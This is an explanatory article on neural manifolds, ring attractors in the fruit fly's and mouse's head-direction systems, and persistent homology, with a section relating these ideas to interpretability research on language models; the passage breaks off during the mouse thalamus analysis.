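# Neural manifolds in neuroscience and what they say about artificial networks

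## The activity of many neurons as points on a shape

A neural manifold is a low-dimensional shape on or near which the joint activity of a population of neurons lies. Neuroscientists began to look for such shapes when they could record many neurons at once. The firing rates of N neurons at one moment can be treated as a point in a space with N dimensions. In several brain circuits, the points recorded over time gather on a ring, a doughnut-shaped surface or a thin curved sheet, rather than scattering throughout the space. More recently, researchers who study the insides of artificial neural networks have found similar curves in language models and describe them in the neuroscientists' terms.

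The older approach was to study neurons one at a time. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed edges to cats and measured how often single neurons in the visual cortex fired spikes, the electrical pulses by which neurons signal. Many of the neurons fired most for an edge at one particular angle and less as the edge turned away from it. A graph of a neuron's average firing rate against a variable such as the edge's angle is called its tuning curve. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, review how tuning curves relate to the view of population activity as points in a space. Their main result is that a population's tuning curves determine the shape its activity traces. The shape does not determine the tuning curves, because populations with different tuning can trace the same shape.

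It helps to study neurons as a population because they vastly outnumber the things they represent or control. In the primary motor cortex, millions of neurons control the few muscles used in a movement, as Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021) point out in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*. Most of the neurons' signals must therefore be redundant, and a manifold is a way to describe that redundancy.

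### From a recording to a cloud of points

De and Chaudhuri (2023) describe the usual procedure in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*. The experimenter divides the recording into short time windows and counts each neuron's spikes in each window. The counts for one window form a population activity vector. If three neurons fire 2, 0 and 5 spikes in a window, the vector is the point (2, 0, 5) in a space with one axis per neuron. An hour of recording in 0.1-second windows gives 36,000 points. The shape of this cloud of points does not depend on their order in time, and two windows half an hour apart give the same point if each neuron fired the same number of spikes in both.

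Westheimer (2026), in *Neural and perceptual manifolds regarded geometrically*, calls such a point the state of the nervous system. This overstates what the point represents, because electrodes and microscopes record only some of the neurons in a circuit, and the axes represent only those neurons.

In mathematics, a manifold is a set of points that looks like ordinary flat space up close. A ring is a manifold because any short arc of it resembles a piece of a straight line, but a figure of eight is not, because it crosses itself. Kriegeskorte and Wei describe two neurons whose joint activity traces a curve that crosses itself, and a third neuron whose activity separates the curve at the crossing. Their conditions for a population to trace a true manifold are that the tuning curves are continuous, no two stimuli evoke the same pattern, and noise is ignored. Real recordings always contain noise,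 so the points form a cloud with some thickness. Some researchers also use the word more loosely. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) follows vision research in using it for the cloud of responses to all the variants of one category.

"Dimension" can mean three different numbers here. The dimension of the whole space is the number of recorded neurons, regardless of their activity. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the manifold. It is one for a ring, flat or warped, because an angle locates every point on it. The embedding dimension is the number of dimensions of the surrounding space that the manifold occupies, which is two for a flat ring and three or more for a warped one. *Statistical physics, Bayesian inference and neural information processing* (2023) defines the embedding dimension strictly, as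 the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the whole manifold. Noise spreads a little activity into every direction, so for real data Jazayeri and Ostojic count the dimensions that capture a fixed share of the variance, commonly 80%.

The intrinsic dimension can be much smaller than the embedding dimension. The activity of head-direction cells in the mouse thalamus traces a ring, which Jazayeri and Ostojic compare to a twisted elastic band. Its intrinsic dimension is one, but its embedding dimension is much larger. For activity in the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex of navigating mice, another group estimated an intrinsic dimension of about three. Two of those dimensions matched the animal's position, and the shape again bent through many more dimensions of the space.

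The topology of a shape is what stays the same when the shape is stretched or bent without tearing or gluing. A circle, an ellipse and the twisted elastic band have the same topology, one piece with one loop. A line segment has no loop, while a torus, the surface of a doughnut, has two independent loops and encloses a cavity. A neural manifold should have the same topology as the variable it represents. Head direction returns to its start after 360°, so the activity of a population that represents it faithfully must trace something with a loop, however crumpled. Persistent homology, a method that counts loops and cavities in a cloud of points, can find the loop even when no two-dimensional plot of the data shows it.

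### A ring from eight neurons

Take eight neurons that respond to the direction θ in which an animal's head points. Each has a preferred direction φ, and these stand 45° apart, from 0° round to 315°. Give every neuron a cosine tuning curve, with a firing rate in spikes per second of

r(θ) = 10 + 10 cos(θ − φ).

A neuron fires at 20 when the head points in its preferred direction and falls silent when the head points the opposite way. For θ = 0° the population activity vector is

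(20, 17.1, 10, 2.9, 0, 2.9, 10, 17.1)

and for θ = 45° the same numbers move along by one place:

(17.1, 20, 17.1, 10, 2.9, 0, 2.9, 10).

The identity cos(θ − φ) = cos θ cos φ + sin θ sin φ lets us write every such vector as the sum of a constant part, in which all eight neurons fire at 10, and two fixed patterns weighted by 10 cos θ and 10 sin θ. One pattern has the entries cos φ and the other sin φ. The patterns are perpendicular, and each has length 2 because the squares of its eight entries add up to 4. As the head turns, the vector therefore moves around a circle of radius 20, centred on the point where all neurons fire at 10. The circle lies in a two-dimensional plane within the eight-dimensional space, and one number locates a point on it. Two neurons are enough to produce a ring, as Kriegeskorte and Wei note. If their cosine curves are 90° apart, they trace a circle, and at other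 offsets an ellipse.

Many real tuning curves are narrower than a cosine. Any tuning curve on a circle is a constant plus a sum of cosines, called its harmonics, that complete one, two, three or more cycles per turn of the head. By the same identity, the harmonic with k cycles contributes the patterns cos kφ and sin kφ, which span a plane, and the state goes around a circle in that plane k times as the head turns once. Each harmonic adds two dimensions. *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (2017) calls the closed curves that the state traces ring manifolds. With one harmonic the ring is a circle, and with more it winds over the surface of a higher-dimensional sphere without crossing itself.

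The effect is large at realistic tuning widths. Suppose there are now 72 neurons, one every 5°, with bell-shaped (Gaussian) tuning curves wrapped round the circle. The width is the standard deviation of each curve.

| Width of tuning curve | Intrinsic dimension | Variance in the two largest dimensions | Dimensions that hold 95% of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 1 | 96% | 2 |
| 30° | 1 | 64% | 5 |
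| 15° | 1 | 32% | 10 |

De and Chaudhuri calculate that, with many neurons, about 1.96/(√2·π·σ) dimensions hold 95% of the variance, where σ is the tuning width as a fraction of the full circle. For a width of 15° that gives 10.6, including one dimension for the constant part. Halving the width doubles the number. The number grows exponentially with the number of variables, and for broad Gaussian tuning to eight variables they find that holding 95% of the variance takes more than 600,000 dimensions. A researcher who looks only for flat structure will badly overestimate how many variables such a population represents.

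The calculation doesn't assume any connections between the neurons. Eight unconnected cells would trace the same circle if an outside input gave each of them its cosine tuning, and each degree of head turn would still move the state by 0.35 spikes per second, wherever on the ring it started. Something close to this probably happens in vision. When a mouse sees striped patterns at different angles, the activity of neurons in its visual cortex forms a loop. *Topological structure of population activity in mouse visual cortex encodes densely sampled stimulus rotations* attributes shapes like this more to the stimuli than to the circuit's own dynamics, because the stimulus strongly drives responses in the visual system.

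### Shapes that the dynamics enforce

How much a manifold reveals about a circuit is open to dispute. *Model Predictive Control on the Neural Manifold* distinguishes the view that manifolds are a convenient summary of correlated data from the view that they reveal more basic dynamics governing the circuit. The second view has its clearest support when the circuit itself maintains the manifold, an idea that attractor theory makes precise.

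*Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2022) starts from a dynamical system, which is a set of variables and the rules by which they change over time. An attractor is a minimal set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. The simplest is a single point, like the bottom of a bowl for a marble. A network can have several separate attractors, and it settles into the one that lies downhill from its starting state. A continuous attractor is an unbroken (or nearly unbroken) set of stable states, like the floor of a circular gutter. A marble pushed up the side rolls back down, but a marble pushed along the gutter stays where it stops. In a continuous attractor network, the connections between neurons keep activity within the stable set. Strong positive feedback sustains some patterns of activity, broader inhibition suppresses others, and a symmetry in the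 connections makes all the patterns in the set equally stable. A ring attractor is a network whose stable states form a ring.

This gives the network a memory and protects it from noise. If independent noise hits each of N neurons, only a fraction K/N of it points along a K-dimensional manifold. For a ring of 1,000 neurons, that fraction is a thousandth. The feedback removes the rest, but nothing corrects the part along the manifold, so the stored value slowly drifts.

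Two different circuits can produce the eight-neuron ring. In the relay, the cells have no connections with each other, and a compass signal from elsewhere sets their rates. In the ring attractor, connections among the cells hold the pattern. The two circuits produce identical clouds of points while the compass signal is on. If an experimenter switches the signal off, the relay's cells drop to their resting rate and the ring disappears, while the attractor's activity stays at some point on the ring.

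The results of pushing the state are harder to interpret. Suppose the head points to 0° and an experimenter adds 2 spikes per second to every other neuron and subtracts 2 from the rest. This off-manifold push moves the state a distance of 5.7 from the ring. Both circuits return, the attractor because of its connections and the relay because the compass signal still sets its rates. A return to the ring is therefore weak evidence of an attractor unless the outside signal is absent. An on-manifold push replaces the pattern for 0° with the one for 45°. The relay returns to 0°, but the attractor, with no outside signal to correct it, stays at 45°.

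The relay is harder to tell from a ring attractor if it copies one in another brain region, because its ring would then survive darkness and sleep. Khona and Fiete suggest using the same push along the manifold to distinguish the copy from the source. The displacement should persist after the push ends in a region that generates the attractor or feeds into it, and should vanish in a region that only reads it out.

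### Five tests

For a continuous attractor that keeps track of a variable by adding up its velocity, the theory makes six predictions:

- the states lie on a manifold with the dimension and topology of the variable
- equal changes of the variable take up equal lengths of the manifold
- the states sustain themselves without sensory input
- states off the manifold flow back to it
- no point on the manifold is favoured over another, and there is no net flow along it
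- a velocity signal pushes the state along the manifold.

Khona and Fiete's criteria overlap with these and also include evidence from anatomy. Together, the criteria reduce to five tests that apply to any manifold, in a brain or elsewhere.

1. Shape. The activity has the dimension and topology of the variable, evenly spaced. The relay passes this test too, so a pass says nothing yet about mechanism.
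2. Persistence. The same shape, with the same relations between cells, remains across environments, in sleep and without tuned input. Khona and Fiete treat this invariance as the defining prediction of attractor dynamics. Low-dimensional activity alone is not enough for them, since low-dimensional inputs or a narrow feedforward projection would also produce it.
3. Return. After an off-manifold push, with no outside signal to restore it, the state flows back to the manifold.
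4. Wiring. The connections are of a kind that would produce the manifold. Khona and Fiete count this as strong support but do not require it. Scrambling the positions of the cells leaves the dynamics unchanged, and the symmetry can also be hidden if part of it lies in the connections that lead out of the circuit.
5. Movement. Moving the state along the manifold changes what the circuit represents or does, in step with the distance moved. In a continuous attractor the state then stays at its new position, and no position pulls harder than its neighbours.

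Few systems have been checked against all five. Head direction is the best case. A ring attractor strongly implies that the activity has one intrinsic dimension, though it may have many embedding dimensions. *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction* (2020) found it unclear whether any other neural system had such well-defined intrinsic dimensions. Later evidence has made grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves, a comparably strong case.

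### Why researchers on language models cite this work

A language model such as Claude or Llama is usually a transformer, a network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each token position, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer takes as input and adds to. This vector corresponds to the population activity vector in neuroscience. Researchers run many texts through the model and save one vector per token, which gives them a cloud of points.

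Interpretability researchers, who study how such networks compute, have mostly looked for straight lines in that cloud. A feature is a property that the network represents in its activations, often as a direction. The further the activation vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the property is present. This approach assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) describe in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* as the claim that activations decompose into concepts along single, roughly perpendicular directions. A space has only as many exactly perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. In superposition, a network stores more features than that, which causes interference between them. Sparse autoencoders are used to separate these features by rewriting each activation vector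 as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

A curved manifold fits this scheme badly, because no single direction follows a ring. A dictionary of directions can still cover a curve with several features, each active over one stretch of it, much as bell-shaped tuning curves cover a range of angles. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found this arrangement where Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks its position in a line of text. They compare the features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular spot. They say the analogy is imperfect, but expect closer work between the fields to be useful.

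Others cite neuroscience more broadly. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay by an interpretability company, opens by citing both Khona and Fiete and Kriegeskorte and Wei for the idea that people think with structured concepts. It objects that, in practice, sparse autoencoders "shatter" manifolds into small pieces whose connection is hard to see. *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a "geometric turn" in interpretability that follows an earlier one in neuroscience. It also repeats a warning from neuroscience that a variable an observer can read from the activity may not matter to the system. The post adds that this warning is easier to act on in a language model, where a researcher can change any activation and see what happens.

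That makes the movement test easy to run, and its result can differ from what the shape suggests. The seven days of the week lie in order around a ring inside several language models. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved the activations of Llama-3.1-8B around that ring at constant speed from an early layer. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days, as though the ring were seven separate states.

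## The fruit fly's compass

The clearest example of a ring attractor in any brain is a small circuit in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* that tracks the direction the fly is facing. Theorists had proposed such circuits for rats about twenty years before this one was discovered. James Ranck had reported head-direction cells in the rat brain in 1984. Each cell fires at a high rate only when the head points in one direction, wherever the rat is.

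Skaggs, Knierim and colleagues (1995), in *A Model of the Neural Basis of the Rat's Sense of Direction*, reviewed what a model of these cells had to explain. The cells keep their tuning for some time after the lights go out, although it gradually drifts. When one cell's preferred direction shifts, those of the other recorded cells shift by the same amount. The tuning also partly survives when someone turns the rat in the dark, so the cells must receive signals from the vestibular system, the balance organs of the inner ear.

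In their model, the cells form a circle in order of preferred direction. The circle shows how the cells are connected, not where they are in the brain. Cells close together on the circle excite each other, and cells far apart inhibit each other. As a result, the only stable pattern is a single cluster of active cells, called a bump. The bump's position on the circle is the network's estimate of where the head points.

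### Why a bump forms, and why it can rest anywhere

Kechen Zhang gave the theory a compact mathematical form in 1996. Wang and Zhang (2020), in *Equilibrium States and Their Stability in the Head-Direction Ring Network*, write his equation as

τ ∂u(θ, t)/∂t = −u(θ, t) + (1/2π) ∫ w(θ − φ) g(u(φ, t)) dφ + I.

Here u(θ, t) is the state of the neuron with preferred direction θ, the function g converts that state into a firing rate, and I is input from outside the ring. The term −u is a leak, which makes u decay to zero with time constant τ if nothing else drives the neuron. The integral adds up the signals from all the neurons on the ring. The weight w depends only on the difference θ − φ between two preferred directions, so the wiring looks the same from every position on the ring. The argument that follows relies mainly on this rotational symmetry.

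A convenient choice of weights is w = J_I + J_E cos(θ − φ). The negative number J_I inhibits all neurons equally. The positive number J_E makes neurons with similar preferences excite each other and neurons with opposite preferences inhibit each other. Let the firing rate equal u when u is positive and zero otherwise, and let the outside input be a constant c.

One possible state is uniform activity. The cosine part of the weights cancels around the circle, which leaves u = J_I u + c, so every neuron sits at c/(1 − J_I). Now suppose that noise adds a small ripple, ε cos(θ − ψ), with its crest at some angle ψ. The cosine weights return a ripple of the same shape, multiplied by J_E/2 because the average of cos² over a circle is one half. The leak removes the ripple at rate 1, so

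τ dε/dt = (J_E/2 − 1) ε.

If J_E is below 2, the ripple dies out and activity stays uniform, but above 2 the ripple grows exponentially and its crest forms at a random position. The growth stops because the neurons on the far side of the circle fall silent and no longer contribute to the feedback. The bump settles at the width where excitation from the active neurons exactly balances the leak. For J_E = 4, half the circle is active. Stronger excitation makes the bump narrower, and the inhibition sets its height.

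The bump can rest at any angle because the network is rotationally symmetric. Wang and Zhang prove this by putting a rotated copy of a resting bump, u(θ − θ₀), into the equation. The weights depend only on differences in angle and the integral covers the whole circle, so θ₀ drops out and the rotated copy is also a resting state. For symmetric weights, they also construct an energy, a quantity that never increases as the network runs. All the rotated copies have the same energy, so nothing pushes the bump from one angle to another.

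If the weight profile also has a strong component with two cycles around the circle, the ring can support two bumps on opposite sides. Wang and Zhang point out that if such a pair rotated at half the animal's turning speed, each cell would still fire for only one head direction, so recordings from single cells could not reveal the second bump.

### How turns move the bump

A compass also has to follow the animal's turns. Claudi, Chandra and Fiete (2025), in *A theory and recipe to construct general and biologically plausible integrating continuous attractor neural networks*, derive what this requires. For a bump to move at speed v without changing shape, each neuron's activity must change at a rate equal to v times the slope of the bump at that neuron. An outside input with exactly that shape would work, but its source would need to know where the bump currently is. The connections can supply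 the push instead, because they already produce the shape of the bump and hence its slope. If each neuron sends its signals to targets shifted by a small angle δ around the circle, the bump moves at speed

v = δ/τ.

With τ = 0.1 seconds, following a turn of 90° per second takes an offset of 9°.

A fixed offset would keep the bump moving when the animal is still. Skaggs and colleagues solved this by adding two groups of rotation cells, one for left turns and one for right turns. Each rotation cell receives input from the head-direction cell at the same place on the circle and from vestibular cells that respond to turns in one direction. It fires only when both inputs are active. During a right turn, the right rotation cells at the bump fire and excite the head-direction cells just to its right. The bump moves and activates the next rotation cells, and so on until the turn ends.

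Faster turns produce stronger vestibular input, which moves the bump faster. The bump's position is therefore its starting position plus the sum of all turns since then, which is the integral of the turning speed. Keeping track of direction or position by adding up one's own movements is called path integration. Errors also add up, so the model includes visual cells whose connections to the ring strengthen with experience. A stable landmark can then correct the bump's position.

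### The fine-tuning problem

All of this depends on exact symmetry, but real synapses vary in strength and real neurons differ in excitability. Skaggs and colleagues remarked that large departures from symmetry might give the circle "strong attractors at a few points". Each irregularity makes the energy slightly lower at some angles than at others, so the bump slides towards the nearest dip and can rest at only a few separate points instead of anywhere on the ring.

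A ring with few neurons should have this problem even if its wiring is perfectly regular, because there are gaps between the neurons' preferred directions. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* (Noorman, Hulse and colleagues, 2024) lists three symptoms. The bump should drift to one of a few standard positions when the animal stops turning, stay stuck during slow turns, and move at a speed that depends on its position on the ring during faster turns. Theorists therefore assumed that an accurate compass needs many neurons, so finding one in the fly was surprising.

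### The bump in the ellipsoid body

The fly's compass neurons, called E-PG neurons, have dendrites that fill the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped structure in the middle of the brain. Each neuron occupies one wedge, so the circle that was only a diagram in the rat model is a physical ring in the fly. Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman reported in 2015 that a single bump of activity travels around this ring as a walking fly turns, and that the bump persists in darkness. They could watch the whole ring at once under a microscope, using a protein that glows when calcium enters an active neuron.

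Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, then imaged flies that were flying in place with their heads fixed. The image on a surrounding screen rotated in response to each fly's attempted turns. The neurons formed a single bump whether the screen showed one bright bar or a complex scene, so a hidden second bump is not a concern here. In darkness the bump persisted but seldom followed the fly's turns, though it does in walking flies. The tether may have deprived the flies of signals from the halteres, small organs that sense rotation.

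The bump could also persist in darkness if the ring were a relay that copies its heading from another brain region. To test this, researchers gave the E-PG neurons a light-sensitive channel and aimed a laser at one part of the ring. A new bump formed there, and the old one shrank and disappeared. When they switched off the laser, the new bump settled at the height that sensory input normally produces, then stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly away. A relay would have returned to the old heading. The circuit therefore passes the movement test. The experiment is also evidence for return, because the light had pushed the activity beyond its normal pattern and that pattern came back at the new angle.

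Two further experiments narrowed down the mechanism. In the first, the researchers stimulated one site with constant laser power while raising the power at another. Above a certain power the bump at the first site always vanished, which suggests that the neurons suppress each other, and not merely that a bump blocks visual input to the rest of the ring. In the second, they turned the laser off and watched the artificial bump move. It drifted gradually to neighbouring positions, as a ring attractor predicts, whereas in a simple winner-take-all network it would sometimes vanish and reappear far away.

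They also used light to estimate how far the excitation reaches. They stimulated two patches of the ring, each 22.5° wide and either 90° or 180° apart, and measured how much light made the bump jump from one patch to the other. A ring with broad cosine-shaped weights needs more light for the longer jump. In the flies, both jumps took about the same amount, which fits narrow excitation between neighbours and flat inhibition everywhere else.

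### The predicted wiring

Electron microscopy has since let researchers check the connections directly. A connectome is a map of every neuron and synapse in a piece of tissue, and several now exist for the fly brain. E-PG neurons with similar preferred directions share more synapses than those with different ones. PEN neurons receive input from E-PG neurons and send signals back to them with an offset around the ring. They respond to both heading and turning speed, and fill the role that Skaggs and colleagues gave to rotation cells.

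This order is hard to see in the raw data, where the neurons are in no particular sequence and the synapse counts vary. *Graph embeddings for identifying symmetries in Connectomes* (Shan and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) presents a method that finds it without recordings of activity. The method assigns each neuron a point in space and adjusts the points until the distances between them predict the synapse counts, with separate settings for each pair of cell types. The points for the E-PG neurons fell close to a circle, and sorting the neurons by their angle on it revealed the expected banded pattern of connections. A version that allows for rotations between cell types also recovered the offset in the PEN pathway. The symmetry is only approximate, since no rotation of the real wiring leaves it exactly unchanged.

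The connectome alone can't show whether such irregular wiring can hold a bump, because it gives the number of synapses but not their strength or the neurons' excitability. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, built a model of 155 neurons from the connectome, including the Δ7 neurons, which carry inhibition around the ring. Liu then tried 400 combinations of six unknown properties.

| Wiring | Combinations that hold a bump | Best memory score when tuned separately (1 is perfect) |
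|---|---|---|
| Real connectome | 42% | 0.88 |
| PEN connections shuffled | 10% | 0.70 |
| Δ7 outputs shuffled | 5% | 0.75 |
| Circuit rewired at random | 0% | below 0.29 |

The separate tuning matters because modellers often tune the unknown properties to make the real wiring work and then reuse them in the scrambled versions, which puts those versions at a disadvantage. With separate tuning, partly shuffled circuits can still hold a heading moderately well, but over a much narrower range of settings, and many integrate turns in the wrong direction. The real circuit moved the bump the correct way in 86% of the cases in which it could hold one.

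Liu found from the wiring that inhibition through the Δ7 neurons is strongest on the opposite side of the ring, whereas Kim and colleagues had inferred from the laser experiments that inhibition is equally strong all around it. But neurons that bring visual signals to the ellipsoid body also inhibit the E-PG neurons all around the ring.

Other work supports the role of the PEN neurons. *Quantifying the cost of network computations to unpack structure-function relationships* (2026) calculated the best input for updating the heading in a ring attractor of 25 neurons. This input closely matches the fly's two shift populations, which balance each other when the fly is not turning. *A multi-resolution imaging and analysis pipeline for comparative circuit reconstruction in insects* (2026) traced E-PG-like neurons in six insect species and found nearly the same overall shape in all of them, which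 suggests that the basic anatomy is old.

### A continuous ring from four neurons

The fly has dozens of E-PG neurons, but many share a preferred direction, so the ring has only about 8 or 16 distinct units. Noorman and colleagues looked for the expected effects of having so few units in ten flies that walked on an air-supported ball in darkness. They compared the bump's position at the start and end of each pause in walking. Most changes were close to zero, and the bump didn't collect at 8 or 16 favoured positions. It also didn't stall during slow turns or change speed at regular places around the ring.

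Marcella Noorman first set out to prove that a small network could not do this without extra ingredients, according to *Small brains can accomplish big things, according to new theoretical research* (2024), an article from Janelia, the institute where she worked. The proof failed because four neurons are enough, given the cosine weights described above and exactly the right value of J_E.

Let the four neurons prefer 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. The connection between two neurons has strength (J_I + J_E cos Δ)/4, where Δ is the angle between their preferred directions. The right value is J_E = 4. The cosine part of the connection is then 1 from a neuron to itself, 0 to its neighbours and −1 to the neuron opposite. Suppose the fly faces somewhere between 0° and 90°, so that only the 0° and 90° neurons are active, with rates r₁ and r₂. Each neuron's excitation of itself exactly cancels its leak,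 which leaves the same equation for both:

τ dr₁/dt = τ dr₂/dt = c − (|J_I|/4)(r₁ + r₂).

Inhibition holds the sum of the two rates at 4c/|J_I|, but the difference between them never changes, so any division of the total is stable. Each division represents a different heading. If the 0° neuron has all the activity, the heading is 0°, and if the two neurons share it equally, the heading is 45°. These stable states form a straight line segment. As the heading passes 90°, the 0° neuron falls silent just as the 180° neuron begins to fire, and a new segment begins. Four segments joined end to end make a closed loop, which has the topology of a ring.

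The same example illustrates the fine-tuning problem. If J_E is 4.04, self-excitation exceeds the leak by 1%. With τ = 0.1 seconds, the difference between the two rates grows by a factor of e every 10 seconds, and the bump slides to the nearer of the two preferred directions. If J_E is 3.96, the difference shrinks equally fast and the bump settles halfway between them. In both cases only four resting points remain.

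A ring of N neurons has N − 3 good settings of J_E, each of which keeps a fixed number of neurons active as the bump moves. With six neurons, the settings are 12, 4 and 2.4, for bumps of two, three and four active neurons. The error in J_E that a network can tolerate grows in proportion to N, and so does its resistance to noise. A small brain can therefore match the precision of a large one, but its connections must be more exact.

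This shows that a small ring can be continuous, but not that the fly's ring works this way. The model's cosine weights are broader than the excitation Kim and colleagues inferred, although simulations with other weight profiles gave similar results. The flies' bumps also drifted less than the noisy model predicted. Noorman and colleagues suggest that properties of individual neurons, which the model leaves out, may help hold the bump in place.

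### Fragile models and drifting flies

Networks built on the fly's wiring are sensitive to small changes in their weights, as the theory suggests. In *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, Yad and Nabila (2026) took the compass wiring of four flies and trained networks to hold a heading, adjusting the neurons' gains but not the pattern of connections. After 40 time steps, the networks' typical error was between 0.3° and 1.6°, and most of the networks had formed nearly perfect ring attractors. When the researchers changed all the weights by 1%, the error rose to between 10° and 28°.

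The trained settings also failed on any other fly's wiring, where the error was close to the 90° expected from guessing, and even on different reconstructions of the same fly's brain. Training with added noise made the networks more robust but less precise. This fragility may come more from the training method than from the fly, since training rewarded only precision. Yad and Nabila cite a 2024 analysis by Biswas and colleagues in which each of four connectomes became an exact ring attractor after a few adjustments to the strengths of whole cell types. A living brain could make such adjustments continuously, and theorists have proposed several mechanisms, including one in which neurons rescale their own synapses to keep activity steady.

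The compass in real flies drifts. Yad and Nabila reanalysed recordings from 15 walking flies that Basnak and colleagues had published in 2025. They measured how far the offset between the bump and the fly's heading changed over 40 seconds. The mean squared change was 40.4 square radians in darkness, a typical error of about one full turn, and 5.2 with a bright visual cue. Drift was much slower while the flies were hardly turning. During those periods, the rate in darkness would produce less than 4 square radians in 40 seconds, and it was not reliably higher than the rate with the bright cue. Most of the error in darkness therefore seems to build up during turns, when the circuit has to integrate, rather than while it holds a heading. Some of the error may come from the experimental setup, because a fly on a ball heavier than itself does not receive normal feedback from its movements.

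### Anchoring the compass to landmarks

Vision keeps these errors small, and recent work has identified how the fly learns which landmark goes with which heading. In the rat model, connections from visual cells to head-direction cells strengthen when the cells are active together. In the fly, visual neurons instead inhibit every E-PG neuron, and these inhibitory connections weaken when the neurons they link are active together. When the landmark later appears in the same position, the visual neurons it activates inhibit the matching part of the ring least, and the bump moves there.

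In *Octopamine instructs head direction plasticity*, Plitt, Turner-Evans and colleagues (2025) tested how long this association lasts. They let flies walk with a visual cue, then in darkness for six minutes, then with the cue again. In most flies, the bump returned to the same offset from the cue. The researchers then found a group of neurons that receive signals from the E-PG neurons and release octopamine, a chemical similar to noradrenaline, onto nearby visual inputs. The octopamine signals the bump's current position on the ring to each of those inputs. Activating the octopamine-releasing neurons together with a visual cue changed the connections even when the E-PG neurons were inactive.

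When the researchers blocked octopamine production in these neurons, the bump still followed the fly's turns. But even in the light, it drifted out of alignment with the visual cue, much as a normal fly's bump does in the dark.

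## Head-direction cells in mice, awake and asleep

The fly's compass neurons sit in a physical ring, so a microscope shows the bump directly, but mammalian head-direction cells have no such layout. In *Population dynamics of head-direction neurons during drift and reorientation*, Ajabi, Keinath and colleagues (2023) imaged up to 255 cells at once in the anterodorsal nucleus of the mouse thalamus, a small region where most cells respond to head direction. They found no orderly arrangement of preferred directions in the tissue. The cells of a ring attractor need not sit in a circle, so this isn't evidence against one, but it means that the ring in a mouse has to be found in the cells' activity.

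Early evidence came from pairs of cells. In *Internally organized mechanisms of the head direction sense* (2015), Peyrache, Lacroix and colleagues recorded from the anterodorsal nucleus of the thalamus and from the postsubiculum, a cortical area that receives its output. The correlations between cells were the same in sleep as in waking, and the cells that fired together covered a packet of directions about 60° wide. A sleeping mouse gets almost no directional information from outside, so the pattern must come from within the brain. Correlations between pairs do not show the shape of the whole population's activity, but in 2019 a team of theorists working with Peyrache recovered that shape from the thalamic recordings.

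### How persistent homology finds a loop

Their main tool was persistent homology, which works on any cloud of points. For example, a recording of the earlier eight-neuron ring might contain only eight population activity vectors, one for each heading from 0° to 315° in steps of 45°. These points would lie on a circle with a radius of 20 spikes per second, each 15.3 from its nearest neighbours. A computer given only these eight lists of firing rates doesn't have the headings, so it must detect the loop from the distances between points.

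Each point is the centre of a ball, and all the balls grow together. While the radius is below 7.7, half the distance between neighbours, the cloud has eight separate pieces. At 7.7 neighbouring balls touch, and the pieces merge into one closed chain with a hole in the middle. The hole shrinks as the balls grow further, and it closes at a radius of 20, when all the balls reach the centre.

A barcode records this history. Each feature gets a horizontal bar, which starts at the radius where the feature appears and stops where it disappears. For the eight points, the bars are:

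| Feature | Appears at radius | Disappears at radius |
|---|---|---|
| Seven of the eight separate pieces | 0 | 7.7 |
| The eighth piece, which absorbs the others | 0 | never |
| The loop | 7.7 | 20 |

The Betti numbers count the connected pieces, loops and enclosed cavities, in that order, at a given radius. Here, they are (8, 0, 0) for the smallest balls, (1, 1, 0) between 7.7 and 20, and (1, 0, 0) after that. A ring has the Betti numbers (1, 1, 0), a sphere (1, 0, 1) and a torus (1, 2, 1). Researchers don't know in advance which radius is right for a recording, so they compute the numbers at every radius and rely on the features that persist over a wide range of radii.

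Noise adds short bars. If it scatters four readings of the same heading to the corners of a square with sides of 4, their balls touch at a radius of 2 and leave a small hole, which closes at 2.8. The resulting bar is less than a tenth as long as the real loop's. More data make the difference clearer by lengthening the real loop's bar. With 36 headings instead of eight, neighbouring balls on the big circle touch at a radius of 1.7.

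A stray point inside the ring does more harm. A single reading in which all eight neurons fired at 10 would lie at the centre, and the hole would close at 10.8 instead of 20. For very noisy data, the 2019 team therefore discarded the 20% of points with the fewest close neighbours.

The calculation uses only distances, so it works in a space of any dimension and on a ring that bends through many dimensions, provided that parts far apart along the ring do not come too close together in the space. Most software simplifies the calculation by joining two points when their balls touch and filling in every triangle whose three corners are joined. For the eight points, this ends the loop at 18.5 rather than 20, which does not change the conclusion.

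### A heading without behavioural data

The recordings came from seven mice that foraged along varying paths in an open arena and slept between sessions. The recordings that allowed good decoding contained 9 to 50 neurons. The team used every thalamic cell in a recording, whether or not it responded to head direction.

The researchers turned the spikes into firing rates, smoothed over about a tenth of a second, and took the square root of each rate. The variability of a spike count grows with the count, and the square root makes it similar for quiet and active neurons. To find the topology, they counted spikes in one-second windows, reduced the data to ten dimensions with Isomap, an algorithm that preserves distances measured along the cloud of data points rather than straight across it, and computed the barcode. The data from all seven mice formed a ring. In one 31-minute recording, the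 barcode had one long bar for a loop, from a radius of about 16 to about 43 in the square-root units, and no long bar for a cavity.

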